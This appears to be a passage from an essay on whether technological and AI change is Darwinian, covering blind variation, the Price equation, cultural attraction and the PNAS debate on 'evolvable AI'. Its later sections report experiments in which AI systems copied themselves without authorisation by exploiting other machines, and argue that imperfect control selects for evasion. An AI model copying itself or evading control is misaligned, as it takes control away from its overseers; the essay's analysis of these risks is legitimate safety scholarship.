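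The philosophers Edward Stein and Peter Lipton offered a more ambitious defence, arguing that biological variation is biased too. An animal with a half-wing may have descendants with a full wing, but is very unlikely to have descendants with an arm in the same place. The half-wing is a result of earlier selection and restricts what can come next. Stein and Lipton held that an inventor's knowledge does the same, so directed invention is what one should expect after many rounds of blind variation and selection.

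Kronfeldner replies that they have overlooked a difference between the half-wing and knowledge. The half-wing limits which changes are possible, but it doesn't make changes that would be useful now more likely than others. Knowledge does make useful ideas more likely, because it helps produce the next idea and is also the standard by which people judge that idea. She contrasts this with a giraffe feeding from a tree. The tree helps select among giraffes, but earlier selection among giraffes did not produce the tree, whereas earlier selection among hypotheses did produce the knowledge that chemists use to judge new ones. Past selection explains how chemists came to have that knowledge, but explaining why their next guess tends to be good still requires coupling.

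This reply also applies to Campbell's own hierarchy. An engineer's good guess may depend on an earlier blind process, perhaps in her ancestors' evolution, as Campbell could argue, but that doesn't make the guess itself blind. Even Principia Cybernetica, a sympathetic source, says that once people have retained some knowledge, new trials "do not need to be blind anymore".

### The search for blind trials in the unconscious

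The remaining defence of this view is that the blind trials happen where nobody can observe them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described a sleepless night after drinking black coffee, when ideas "rose in crowds" and collided until some of them locked together. He supposed that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly and that only the promising combinations reach consciousness. Simonton developed this into a theory in 1988. The theory would support Campbell's view, because the good guesses people are aware of would have been selected from a large number of unconscious ones, like the wings that reach the test flight.

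Kronfeldner finds no good evidence for the hidden population. Psychologists had long known that solutions often come suddenly after a break, and the theory explains this by saying that the unconscious needs time to try combinations. If that were right, a longer break should produce more insights, but Colleen Seifert and her colleagues found that the length of the break alone made no difference. People were considerably more likely to have an insight if they had got stuck on a problem and then come across a clue by chance during the break, though they needed knowledge of the problem to use the clue. Kronfeldner adds that these results don't rule out hidden trials.

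Simonton also found in historical data that the proportion of a creator's works that succeed stays about the same throughout a career. If knowledge guided creators towards success, one might expect older and more knowledgeable ones to have a higher proportion of hits. Kronfeldner objects that the figures count citations and don't measure how people come up with ideas. Combining data from many different settings could also produce a random-looking pattern. A scientist who learns more may also take on harder problems, so her success rate could stay level while her foresight improved.

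Simonton changed his position more than once. By 1999 he was using "blindness" to mean a lack of foresight and no longer tied it to a particular mechanism. In 2005 he said he would drop the Darwinian framework, and the scale of sightedness came later. In each version, the claim about how people produce ideas was weaker than in the 1988 theory.

### What is left of the thesis

Kronfeldner calls much of the dispute "much ado about nothing", and says we can understand creativity just as well without calling it Darwinian. She is right where the dispute is over the word "blind". An engineer's changes are directed towards her target if her knowledge makes her propose good ones more often, even though that knowledge came from past failures.

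But Campbell's second claim doesn't depend on the first. He said that foresight comes from earlier selection and stays reliable only while slower tests continue to check it. Kronfeldner's critique doesn't undermine this claim, and her own account of Kekulé relies on the first half of it. If he is right, foresight should be good where people have tried many similar things and seen the results, and poor where a new design differs from everything in their experience or where they never learn about their mistakes. A company that stopped testing because its engineers were good at predicting results would also gradually lose its reason for trusting them.

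It is harder to say whether the thesis covers all new knowledge, as Campbell claimed. Suppose an engineer uses well-tested equations to work out how thick a beam must be for a bridge longer than any before it. She gets it right the first time, with no failed trials on paper or in her head. Campbell could say the equations already contained the answer, so she gained no new knowledge. The thesis would then hold, but it would not cover a good deal of engineering. If he counted her answer as new knowledge, he would have to find the blind trials that led to it.

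Cziko sees part of the problem. In a later chapter of *Without Miracles*, he grants that some statements of the theory seem true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. He thinks Campbell's claim about all genuine increases in knowledge is bolder and could in principle be false. That is right, but a defender can always place the missing trials earlier in history or deny that a troublesome example is a genuine increase. Without a rule against these replies, it is hard to imagine what would refute the claim.

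The modest version of the thesis is enough to call the choice between design and selection into question, because the wing was plainly designed, yet the engineer selected among variants at every stage. It does not follow from the thesis that her purposes made no difference, or that AI development resembles natural selection more closely than Boudry and Friederich allow.

### Improvement without understanding

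Campbell's account suggests that a technology should be able to improve through selection even when the people who change it don't understand it. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019).

Researchers gave people a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke. The wheel rolled down a sloping track, and participants could slide the weights in or out to make it faster. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, explains that two effects matter. A wheel picks up speed more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a stronger initial push if its weight is unevenly distributed. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and then passed the settings and speeds of the last two to the next person. To test participants'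 understanding, the researchers showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster.

The wheels became faster along the chains, but people at the end of a chain understood the wheel no better than people at the beginning. In a second version, each participant also wrote the next person a theory of how the wheel worked. The theories did not noticeably change the rate of improvement. Most covered only one of the two effects, and people who received such a theory tried a narrower range of settings, which affected what they learned about the wheel. A little foresight can thus narrow a search without making it more successful.

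François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). Technical reasoning is their term for the ability to think about how physical objects act on one another. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. They concluded that technical reasoning, along with the ability to copy others, helps people acquire and improve technology.

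The two results conflict on whether understanding rises, and neither settles how much it contributes. In the replication, understanding could have produced the faster wheels, or seeing faster wheels could have improved people's understanding. In the original experiment, the level test scores show that the chain did not accumulate understanding, but participants may still not have moved the weights blindly. Each of them could have arrived with a rough idea of how wheels behave, and that idea could make each attempt better than chance even if it never improved. A useful test would compare people with a computer that moves the weights at random and keeps the faster wheels by the same rule. If people improved the wheel much more quickly, their ideas must have been helping, even if they couldn't answer the test questions.

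The task also suited trial and error unusually well. Participants learned the speed of each wheel immediately, a bad wheel used up only one attempt, and they could change only four weights. Derex also points out that the task limits improvement, because with fixed parts there is a best possible wheel, and a chain that finds it can't improve further. He distinguishes this optimisation from innovation that uses an additional natural effect, and he thinks such innovation is why human technology keeps advancing.

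Derex's example is the bicycle. Early bicycles had pedals on the front wheel, so makers kept enlarging that wheel to cover more ground with each turn of the pedals. The bicycles became dangerously unstable, and no wheel size could make them both fast and safe. The chain drive solved the problem by separating the bicycle's speed from the size of its wheel. Derex notes that combining effects in this way usually takes time and effort before it brings any benefit, although people sometimes find a useful new effect by luck. Someone who kept only changes that improved the bicycle straight away would have thrown out a half-finished chain drive. Drexler's engineer, who plans six changes together, likewise has an advantage over evolution because each change doesn't have to help straight away.

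Programming contests are closer to real engineering. Elena Miu and colleagues studied 14 years of them in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018). Contestants wrote programs to solve a set problem, and they could see one another's scores and copy one another's code. The researchers compared each entry with the best one so far, calling small changes "tweaks" and large departures "leaps".

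Successful tweaks outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1. The results of leaps varied much more, so a contestant who tried one risked a very poor score for the chance of a large gain. The programs also became more alike over each contest as people concentrated on refining the best solutions. Derex cites this convergence as a sign of optimisation within a fixed space.

The 16 to 1 ratio doesn't show that small steps work better, or that programmers proceed with little foresight. If contestants tried tweaks a hundred times as often as leaps, a leap would still have the better chance of success. A tweak can also show excellent foresight, as when a programmer sees that one line slows down the whole program and rewrites it. The study measured how much code people changed and how well the result performed, which isn't enough to infer what they expected to happen.

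The wheel experiment shows that people can improve a device over several generations without coming to understand it better. Even if Osiurak's group is right that understanding often grows as well, one clear case shows that it doesn't have to. The experiment gives little reason to think that this is typical of fields where science guides design. Its participants had no equations for the wheel and couldn't calculate the best setting, whereas an aircraft engineer can reject most bad wings before building them. The contestants in Miu's study did understand programming, but nobody recorded how far they relied on that understanding. Machine learning also involves a great deal of trial and error, and it could fall anywhere between the wheel experiment and aircraft design. Determining where would require knowing what developers predicted before each change, including the changes they abandoned.

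## The view that directed change and selection act together

The programmers in Miu's contests deliberately changed code and chose whose code to copy, and both decisions shaped the resulting programs. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson treated these two kinds of decision as separate forces in cultural change. People improve what they have learned, and they tend to copy some individuals or practices more than others. On this view, culture evolves even though its variation is partly directed. Researchers have to measure how much each force contributes, and the answer can differ from one field to the next.

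Mesoudi agrees, and wants researchers to add foresight to evolutionary models instead of treating it as a refutation of them. They could simulate people with different degrees of foresight, from none to perfect knowledge of the future, and see which simulation best matches the historical record. Edison is one of his examples of partial direction. W. Bernard Carlson studied Edison's notebooks and found that Edison relied on a few general strategies, such as following several lines of work at once and reusing components in different inventions. These strategies made success more likely, but Edison couldn't use them to predict which line would succeed.

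Mesoudi also points out that biologists' methods, including techniques for reconstructing family trees, already work on human culture. He thinks critics should therefore explain exactly how foresight makes these methods fail. That is fair, but the success of the tree techniques is weak evidence of selection, because they work wherever later versions descend from earlier ones with changes, whether or not anybody planned the changes.

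### Guided variation

Boyd and Richerson's models of guided variation assume that people don't favour the better examples when they learn from others, so any improvement comes from their own experience afterwards. In a simple form of the rule, each learner closes a fixed fraction of the gap between what she learned and a target:

*z*′ = *z* + *a*(*g* − *z*)

Here *z* is the value she learned, *z*′ is the value she passes on, *g* is the target and *a* is a fraction between 0 and 1. She copies the value unchanged if *a* is 0 and reaches the target at once if *a* is 1. Lo and Zhao, who study evolving systems that generate and evaluate variants of themselves, use a learning rule of the same form.

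Suppose that a hundred AI assistants all score 0.4 on a scale of flattery from 0 to 1. Their designers want a score of 0 and close a quarter of the gap with each new version, so the score falls to 0.3, then 0.225, then about 0.17. Selection could not have started this change, because the assistants all began with the same score, and the average would have stayed at 0.4 whichever ones users kept or dropped.

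The main difference between the two forces is that selection needs differences between variants, whereas guided variation can move a population in which all the members are alike. Selection also can't go beyond the variants that already exist. If half the assistants score 0.2 and half score 0.6, users can bring the average down to 0.2 by abandoning the higher-scoring half, but the average will stay there until somebody produces an assistant with a lower score.

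The two forces also affect each other. If two assistants are 0.2 and 0.6 away from the target and designers close a quarter of each gap, the distances become 0.15 and 0.45, and the difference between the assistants shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3. When everyone aims at the same target, guided variation gradually removes the differences that selection depends on.

When people aim at different targets, the effect can be the reverse. If half the designers want blunt assistants and half want charming ones, strong guided variation soon produces two distinct groups, and users' choices then decide which group grows. Mesoudi discusses a 2002 model by Joseph Henrich and Boyd with a similar result. In their model, selection determined the long-run outcome especially when individuals strongly transformed what they learned. Selection can therefore play a large role even when each designer aims well.

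### The Price equation

To measure the forces separately, researchers need a way to divide a change between them. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who later turned to evolutionary theory, published one in 1970. In words, the change in a population's average trait is the sum of two parts. One part arises because some members leave more successors than others. The other arises because successors differ from their parents. In symbols:

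Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

- *z* is the value of the trait in one member of the parent population, and *z̄* is the average value.
- *w* is the number of successors that member leaves, called its fitness, and *w̄* is the average number.
- Δ*z* is the successor's value minus the parent's. If a parent has several successors, Δ*z* is the average difference.
- Δ*z̄* is the change in the average from the parents to the successors.
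- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of *w* × *z* minus *w̄* × *z̄*. It is positive if members with higher values tend to leave more successors.
- E means the average over all the parents.

The first term on the right is the selection term, and the second is usually called the transmission term. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from these definitions alone. Each successor has the value *z* + Δ*z*, and each parent counts *w* times, so the successors' average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / *w̄*. Subtract the parents' average, *z̄*, and the result is

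E(*wz*) / *w̄* − *z̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The first two pieces together equal Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*, by the definition of covariance.

In an invented example, two equally common assistants have flattery scores (*z*) of 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. Other companies copy the first assistant once and the second three times, so the average number of copies (*w*) is 2. The average of *w* × *z* is (1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 2, or 1.0. Subtracting 2 × 0.4 gives a covariance of 0.2, and dividing that by 2 gives a selection term of 0.1. If the copies are exact, the average score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A direct count gives the same answer, because one successor scores 0.2 and three score 0.6.

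If designers reduce every successor's flattery before its release, the selection term stays the same, and the transmission term depends on the size of the reduction.

| Cut to each successor's score | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

In the last row the average doesn't move because the designers' cut offsets the selection for flattery. Companies still copy the more flattering assistant three times as often. Someone who saw only the averages might miss this and conclude that nothing was affecting flattery, or that the designers had ended selection for it. If the designers skip the cut in the next round and companies keep the same preference, flattery will rise again.

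Gardner shows that the covariance also equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope measures how many extra successors go with each extra unit of the trait, and the variance measures how much the parents differ. In the example, a difference of 0.4 in flattery goes with two extra copies, so the slope is 5. The variance is 0.04, and 5 × 0.04 gives the covariance of 0.2. Selection on flattery stops if either the slope or the variance falls to zero. Designers could reduce the variance to zero by giving all the assistants the same flattery score, and the slope would fall to zero if users and companies stopped preferring the flattering ones. Making the same cut to every successor doesn't stop selection, because it neither makes the assistants' scores equal nor stops users and companies from preferring the flattering ones.

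Guided variation also shrinks the difference between the two kinds of assistant. If the designers move each successor's score a fifth of the way to zero, the scores become 0.16 and 0.48, and the average again stays at 0.4. Because the scores are now closer together, the same preference among companies will change the average less next time.

### Cultural attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and other researchers who study cultural attraction think that transformation explains more of culture than selection does. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, start from the observation that people often rebuild what they learn instead of copying it. A student who sees a lecturer misspell a word usually writes the correct spelling in her notes. If she only copied, the mistake would pass into her notes and perhaps into other people's. Because students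 correct such mistakes, different spellings by lecturers lead to the same spelling in students' notes.

Claidière and his coauthors use the term "attractor" for a form that people's changes tend towards. A child hears adults use the word "red" for many shades, but she is likely to settle on much the same typical red as everyone else, because human colour vision makes that shade stand out. No shade stands out in this way for less basic colour words, such as "crimson", and people differ more in what they mean by them.

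Claidière and colleagues count guided variation as one type of attraction. For example, fishermen designing a hook imagine how it will work on the local fish, so similar fish lead them to similar hooks. Attraction also includes changes that nobody intends as improvements, such as the convergent transformation that gradually shortens a story. Claidière and colleagues also treat selection as a special case, in which a form becomes common mainly by producing more of its own kind.

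One of their examples is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin. In an imaginary community, some people say "dar-ta" and others say "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five later uses of the same one. But "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better, so each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Even if "day-ta" starts as one use in a thousand, it ends up as 86 per cent of uses. Both pronunciations reproduce themselves at the same rate, so the change comes from people who hear one form and say the other.

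Nettle (2020) makes a similar case with the Price equation in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. He simulated a thousand singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them accurately on average. In another, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, learners preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that their own songs still came out simpler. The average song became simpler in all three versions, along almost identical curves. Selection caused the change in the first version, played no part in the second and worked against it in the third. The third resembles the flattery example with a cut larger than 0.1.

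Nettle also draws on laboratory experiments in which people pass a story, a tune or an invented language along a chain. Each participant has exactly one successor, so selection cannot act between participants. Even so, regular grammar and rhythms typical of human music appear within a few generations. He asks how important selection can be if so much order arises without it.

The experiments show that transformation can produce such patterns. They can't show that it is stronger than selection outside the laboratory, because they left selection out. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas included both forces in a study of urban legends. They found that people preferred to read the more disgusting stories and also made the stories more disgusting when they retold them.

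In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich object that mental tendencies shared by all humans cannot explain why tools suit local conditions so closely. John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the Arctic in 1846, and all its members eventually died of starvation and scurvy. They spent their second winter on King William Island, an area rich in game where the Central Inuit have lived for at least 700 years. The explorers had the same mental abilities as the Inuit but lacked their seal harpoons, their snow houses and the knowledge behind them.

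The objection works against an account based only on universal features of the mind. But Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, point out that Sperber always included the environment among the causes of attraction, so hooks that suit the local fish fit his account easily. Boyd and his coauthors think Franklin's men had ample time to learn. They take the men's failure as evidence that individuals cannot invent such technology and that populations develop it gradually. A population could do so by copying the best hunters, by each person making small improvements, or both. Boyd and his coauthors credit both individual learning and selective copying.

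However, if attraction is defined widely enough to include mental habits, the environment and selection, then almost any lasting cultural change is a case of attraction, and calling it one explains little. Claidière and his coauthors accept this. For them, attraction is a pattern that has to be explained by its causes. They also say that the relative importance of copying and reconstruction is a factual question in each case, which is close to Mesoudi's view.

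### Mesoudi's comparison

Mesoudi's later paper, *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (2020), combines the two forces in one simulation. Each individual has a trait with a value up to 100, and the population starts at around 10. A new individual copies either the highest value or a randomly chosen one, then changes it by a random amount. Two settings control how often individuals copy the highest value and how far their changes lean upwards. Either force alone takes the population close to 100, so a steady rise doesn't show which one caused it. For example, portraits in which the sitter looks directly at the viewer became more common over time. Painters may have changed their own style, or beginners may have copied painters who already used a direct gaze.

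The simulations did differ in two ways. Selection started slowly, because few individuals had a high value at first, then sped up and levelled off, while transformation started at full speed. Selection also worked faster in larger populations, which contain more variation, but population size made no difference to transformation. Neither difference is a reliable way to tell the two processes apart in real data. Other researchers have shown that transformation can also start slowly if some people are more prone to it than others, and historians often don't know how large a population was.

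Mesoudi therefore recommends looking at individual traditions in detail. His best example of selection is the sound hole of the violin. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, makers of the violin and its ancestors changed the hole from a circle to the modern f-shape, which gives a much more powerful sound. Hadi Nia and colleagues measured how fast the shape changed and found the change slow enough that small accidents of craftsmanship could explain it, provided makers copied the instruments that sounded better. In the early nineteenth century, Félix Savart and François Chanot used scientific principles to design new violins, and both designs sounded worse than the standard one.

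This is good evidence that selection without much foresight could have produced the f-hole, but weaker evidence that it did. A maker who deliberately lengthened the holes a little, because he thought longer ones sounded better, would leave the same record as one whose knife slipped. The failures of Savart and Chanot show that foresight was poor for large changes to the violin, but they are only two cases.

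Bloodletting is Mesoudi's main example of transformation. Many societies adopted it independently although it doesn't cure illness, so its effectiveness can't explain why people copied it. In experiments by Helena Miton and colleagues, stories about bloodletting survived retelling better than stories about other treatments, and stories about accidental cuts sometimes turned into stories about bloodletting. People's ideas about illness seem to pull them towards the practice. The pull is directed in that it consistently favours bloodletting, but it doesn't lead towards health.

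Mesoudi concludes that transformation and selection both shape culture, and that their relative importance varies between fields. He expects transformation to matter most in folk tales, folk medicine and art, where the favoured forms come naturally to people, and selection to matter most in science and modern technology, where the best designs are hard for any one person to work out. He also simulated a population in which people strongly tended to change practices towards a simple, intuitive one, while selection favoured complicated, effective ones. The complicated practices built up for a while, but the population then reverted to the simple one.

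His expectation about modern technology is plausible, but his evidence comes from the violin and, more briefly, from glassware and metalworking. Makers of early violins had no theory of acoustics and couldn't test hundreds of designs in a week. Engineers with good theories or fast tests can improve their designs more themselves, before anyone copies their work. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how well they can predict the results of a change, and violins provide no evidence on that.

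Mesoudi and Nettle also disagree about the word "Darwinian". Mesoudi applies it to both genetic and cultural change. Nettle would keep it for cases where selection explains most of the apparent design, since Darwin's distinctive contribution was to show that selection could produce design without directed change. Both agree that selection and transformation occur in culture, and the choice of label doesn't affect measurements of either.

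### The limits of the equation

The Price equation is a form of bookkeeping. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's joke that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that the answer is very useful to a child who is learning the rules. He values the equation as a general definition of selection but accepts that it doesn't predict anything. The figures for the two assistants cover only one round of copying. Both terms would have to be recalculated for the next round, because users may have grown tired of flattery or a new assistant may have appeared.

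A covariance also doesn't show why some variants left more successors. On the Pacific island of Pingelap, people who carried a gene for a severe vision disorder had more descendants than people who didn't. Boyd and colleagues explain that the gene ran in a family of chiefs, who were helped to survive after a typhoon in the 1700s by their rank and not by the gene. Boyd and colleagues therefore deny that natural selection favoured the gene, whereas Nettle holds that selection just means a covariance between a trait and fitness. If selection requires that variants succeed because of their traits, Boyd and colleagues are right, and the first term can include more than selection. For example, companies might copy the flattering assistant because it is cheaper to run, in which case making it less flattering wouldn't reduce its popularity.

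The transmission term is even harder to interpret, and it doesn't measure foresight. It would be the same whether designers set out to reduce flattery by 0.1 or did so accidentally by making answers shorter. Mesoudi adds, crediting the biologist Franjo Weissing, that when selection is strong or depends on how common a trait is, the term also reflects other influences, such as changes in the environment.

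The two terms can also depend on each other, and the equation does not show which force caused the other. The designers may have cut flattery only because they noticed that copying was spreading it. If companies had copied both assistants equally, the designers might not have cut it. Conversely, companies may copy an assistant less once its designers have made it blunter. Finding out which force influenced the other would require knowing what the designers saw and intended, or changing one force in an experiment and watching the other.

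The result also depends on which population one counts. In the wheel experiment, each participant passed settings to exactly one successor, so there was no selection among people, and all the improvement falls in the transmission term. But each participant tried five settings and could learn from the bad ones, so someone who counted individual settings could put some of that improvement in the selection term. Similarly, the engineer's rejections of wings in thought and in the tunnel are selection if the population includes every shape she imagines. If it includes only the wings she builds, those rejections happen before the count starts and look like well-aimed variation. Campbell and his critics could therefore both use the equation correctly and get different answers.

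Whether selection is found also depends on what counts as a successor. Claidière and his coauthors compared how often each pronunciation of "data" led to more of the same, and found no difference. If one instead counts every later use that a pronunciation leads to, in either pronunciation, "dar-ta" has 9 successors and "day-ta" has 5.1, though the community's behaviour is the same. Selection then favours "dar-ta", and transformation towards "day-ta" outweighs it until the shares settle.

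Finally, the equation requires clear lines of descent. Nettle describes two people who develop a theory together by exchanging drafts and objections. Each influences the other many times, so neither is simply the parent, and there is no obvious way to count successors. He adds that when a song draws a little on nearly every earlier song, the idea of a parent stops being useful. The same difficulty arises in AI when engineers combine one company's published method with another's data and a third's code. To separate selection from directed change in AI, an analyst would first have to decide what counts as one system and how much of it came from each predecessor. She would also need records of the versions nobody copied, which enter the equation with a fitness of zero.

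## The view that directed, inherited change makes evolution faster

A population that combines directed change with selection may improve faster than one that relies on selection alone. Some researchers expect this to happen in AI on a large scale. They accept that engineers design changes, and that AI systems may soon design more of them, but they think design speeds up evolution rather than ending it.

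The physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin made this argument in a 1991 essay about artificial organisms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts their view that control over the evolution of such organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Evolution would then be far faster than in biology, because organisms would pass on acquired characteristics directly and new features would come from design instead of random variation. These advantages are separate, since a lineage could inherit everything its members learn but still depend on chance for new ideas, or design improvements but have to remake them every generation.

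In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels apply a similar argument to current technology. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which nobody sets that standard and systems spread by whatever means work.

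The three researchers give several reasons to expect faster evolution, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Developers can write what a system has learned into the form its successors inherit. They can also reuse parts, by adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves) or by merging the weights of two models. A language model can also draw on large libraries of public code. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the researchers argue that a model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. They compare this to bacteria, which can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another lineage without waiting for the right mutation. Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in HUN-REN Centre for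 Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

Some of the evidence cited for the dangers of evolution comes from much simpler systems. In Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that saved effort by exploiting their neighbours, and hosts then evolved resistance. But variation in Tierra came from random errors, so the experiment shows that selfish behaviour can evolve without a designer, but not how much faster designed changes would produce it.

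### Which kinds of AI inheritance are Lamarckian

AI developers pass on improvements in several ways. The three senses of "Lamarckian" (inheritance of acquired traits, direction towards need, and intention) fit some better than others.

When a developer starts a new model from an old model's trained weights, the new model begins with everything the old one gained or lost in training. This is close to a literal case of inheriting acquired traits. For an animal's young to inherit the stronger muscles it developed, something would have to turn the change in its body into a change in its DNA. A neural network needs no such step, because the developer copies the same numbers that training adjusts. Training is also directed, since gradient descent lowers a measured error, though a lower error may not be what the model needs in order to be kept and used. Only the developer, not the network, sets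 out to improve the network's descendants.

Describing the weights as acquired treats training as part of the model's life. One could instead treat training as development, like the growth of an embryo, with the model's life beginning at release. Using a released model does not normally change its weights, but an agent may acquire notes, instructions and tools. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent can refine its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. If a developer copies those files into the next agent, that agent inherits acquired traits under either definition of a lifetime.

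Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student inherits much of the teacher's ability but not its weights, so the process is more like teaching than heredity. It is Lamarckian in the broad version of the first sense, which includes injuries, because the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Distillation is directed towards resembling the teacher, so it serves any other goal only as far as the teacher already does.

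The third sense fits edited code best, because programmers make edits on purpose. But the program does nothing to acquire such an edit, just as a crop does nothing to acquire a gene that a laboratory inserts. An edit counts as an acquired trait only if it comes from the program's own activity, as when an agent repairs a fault it ran into while working. Whether edits tend towards what is needed depends on how often they help.

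Taking a component from another lineage need not involve acquired traits. It saves time because somebody else has already tested the component, and Campbell would have described the borrower as using the results of that person's trials.

*Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, extends the comparison to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of human text. The model picks up words and phrases that people use often because they appear often in that text. It therefore inherits habits that people acquired. A common phrase is not necessarily useful, so this too is inheritance of acquired traits that is not directed towards need.

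The same paper distinguishes Lamarckian inheritance from the Baldwin effect, in which learning influences evolution although no animal inherits what its parents learned. If animals that learn a useful behaviour survive better, selection favours genes that make it easier to learn, and the behaviour may eventually become instinctive. A company could produce something similar by training every new model from random weights but keeping whichever training recipe worked best. Later models would learn faster, even though each started from scratch. Rapid progress alone therefore does not show that AI systems inherit what earlier systems learned.

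### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied to the April paper with a commentary in PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but according to the reply, Boudry called the three researchers' view of how close it is "overstated".

One disagreement is about whether people can keep control of reproduction. Breeders have selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which do not help an animal escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and the April paper warns that this may close the cognitive gap that lets humans stay in control. Boudry answers that chess computers, after decades of selection for strength, far outplay the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. His example shows that skill at a task does not automatically bring a desire to escape.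 But a chess program can act only on the board, whereas an agent that writes code and operates other computers may have the skills to copy itself.

Control can also be partial. A Human Progress article setting out Boudry's view describes house cats as only partly domesticated. Models with downloadable weights are similar, since their developer cannot decide who copies or modifies them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a further warning from the April paper, that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This requires escaped systems to reproduce with heritable differences, so the ability to evade control would not be passed on if a developer found and deleted every escaped copy.

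The reply to Boudry also argues that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry concedes the point but returns to his comparison with dog breeders, which is weakest for rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem 99 times in 100. Copies of the model that handled a billion tasks would cause about a thousand disasters. A breeder who misjudges a dog has one bad dog, whereas a developer may release the same faulty model to millions of people. Fast development also gives people less time to observe each version before the next one replaces it.

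In discussing how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. The experiments are evidence of copying, which is one condition for evolution. The copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and survive long enough for the differences to matter. The Brighter Side of News reports that the April paper itself described known agents as incapable of full self-replication.

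Boudry's doubts rest partly on biological timescales. In response to the April paper's question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", he objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild. He thinks a drive for self-preservation must either be programmed directly or arise through thousands of generations of blind selection. Müller and colleagues reply that he misread the comparison, which was about prevention. They say that people knew before the pandemic which routes new animal diseases take to reach humans, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all of them.

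If learning and design greatly reduce the number of generations needed for a given change, the number that biology needed is a poor guide to AI. But faster change does not produce selfishness unless something favours selfishness. A system that rapidly gets better at fixing bugs is pursuing a goal that people set, and it could go through thousands of rounds of improvement without acquiring a survival drive.

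Boudry also expects defenders to keep pace with any systems that escape, as antivirus companies have done with computer viruses for decades. Whether they can depends on which side adapts faster. Most computer viruses cannot redesign themselves, so the antivirus companies' success is weak evidence that defenders could keep pace with systems that can. However, defenders could also use AI to speed up their own work.

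Rana and Singh argue that acting on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems requires measurable thresholds. They propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, how those versions come to differ, what selects among them, and which outside resources they can reach. They also want developers to keep lineage records, which would supply some of the data needed to apply the Price equation.

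### Lo and Zhao's model

Lo and Zhao of MIT express the claim about speed mathematically. In their model, each member of a population takes one of two actions. The environment then turns out in one of two ways, the same for everyone. Members whose action suits the environment leave a fixed number of offspring, and the others leave none. An annual plant would fit this model if some of its seeds grew only in wet years and the others only in dry years.

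Let *p* be the probability of a wet year, and let *f* be the share of a lineage's seeds that suit wet years. If all the seeds suit wet years, the lineage dies out in the first dry year. In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is the one whose *f* equals *p*. If six years in ten are wet, 60 per cent of its seeds should suit wet years. Any other mixture costs the lineage some growth, and its average loss per generation is

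*R* = *p* log(*p* / *f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)),

using natural logarithms. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. It is zero when *f* equals *p*, and near that point it rises with the square of the distance, so a lineage twice as far from the best mixture loses about four times as much growth.

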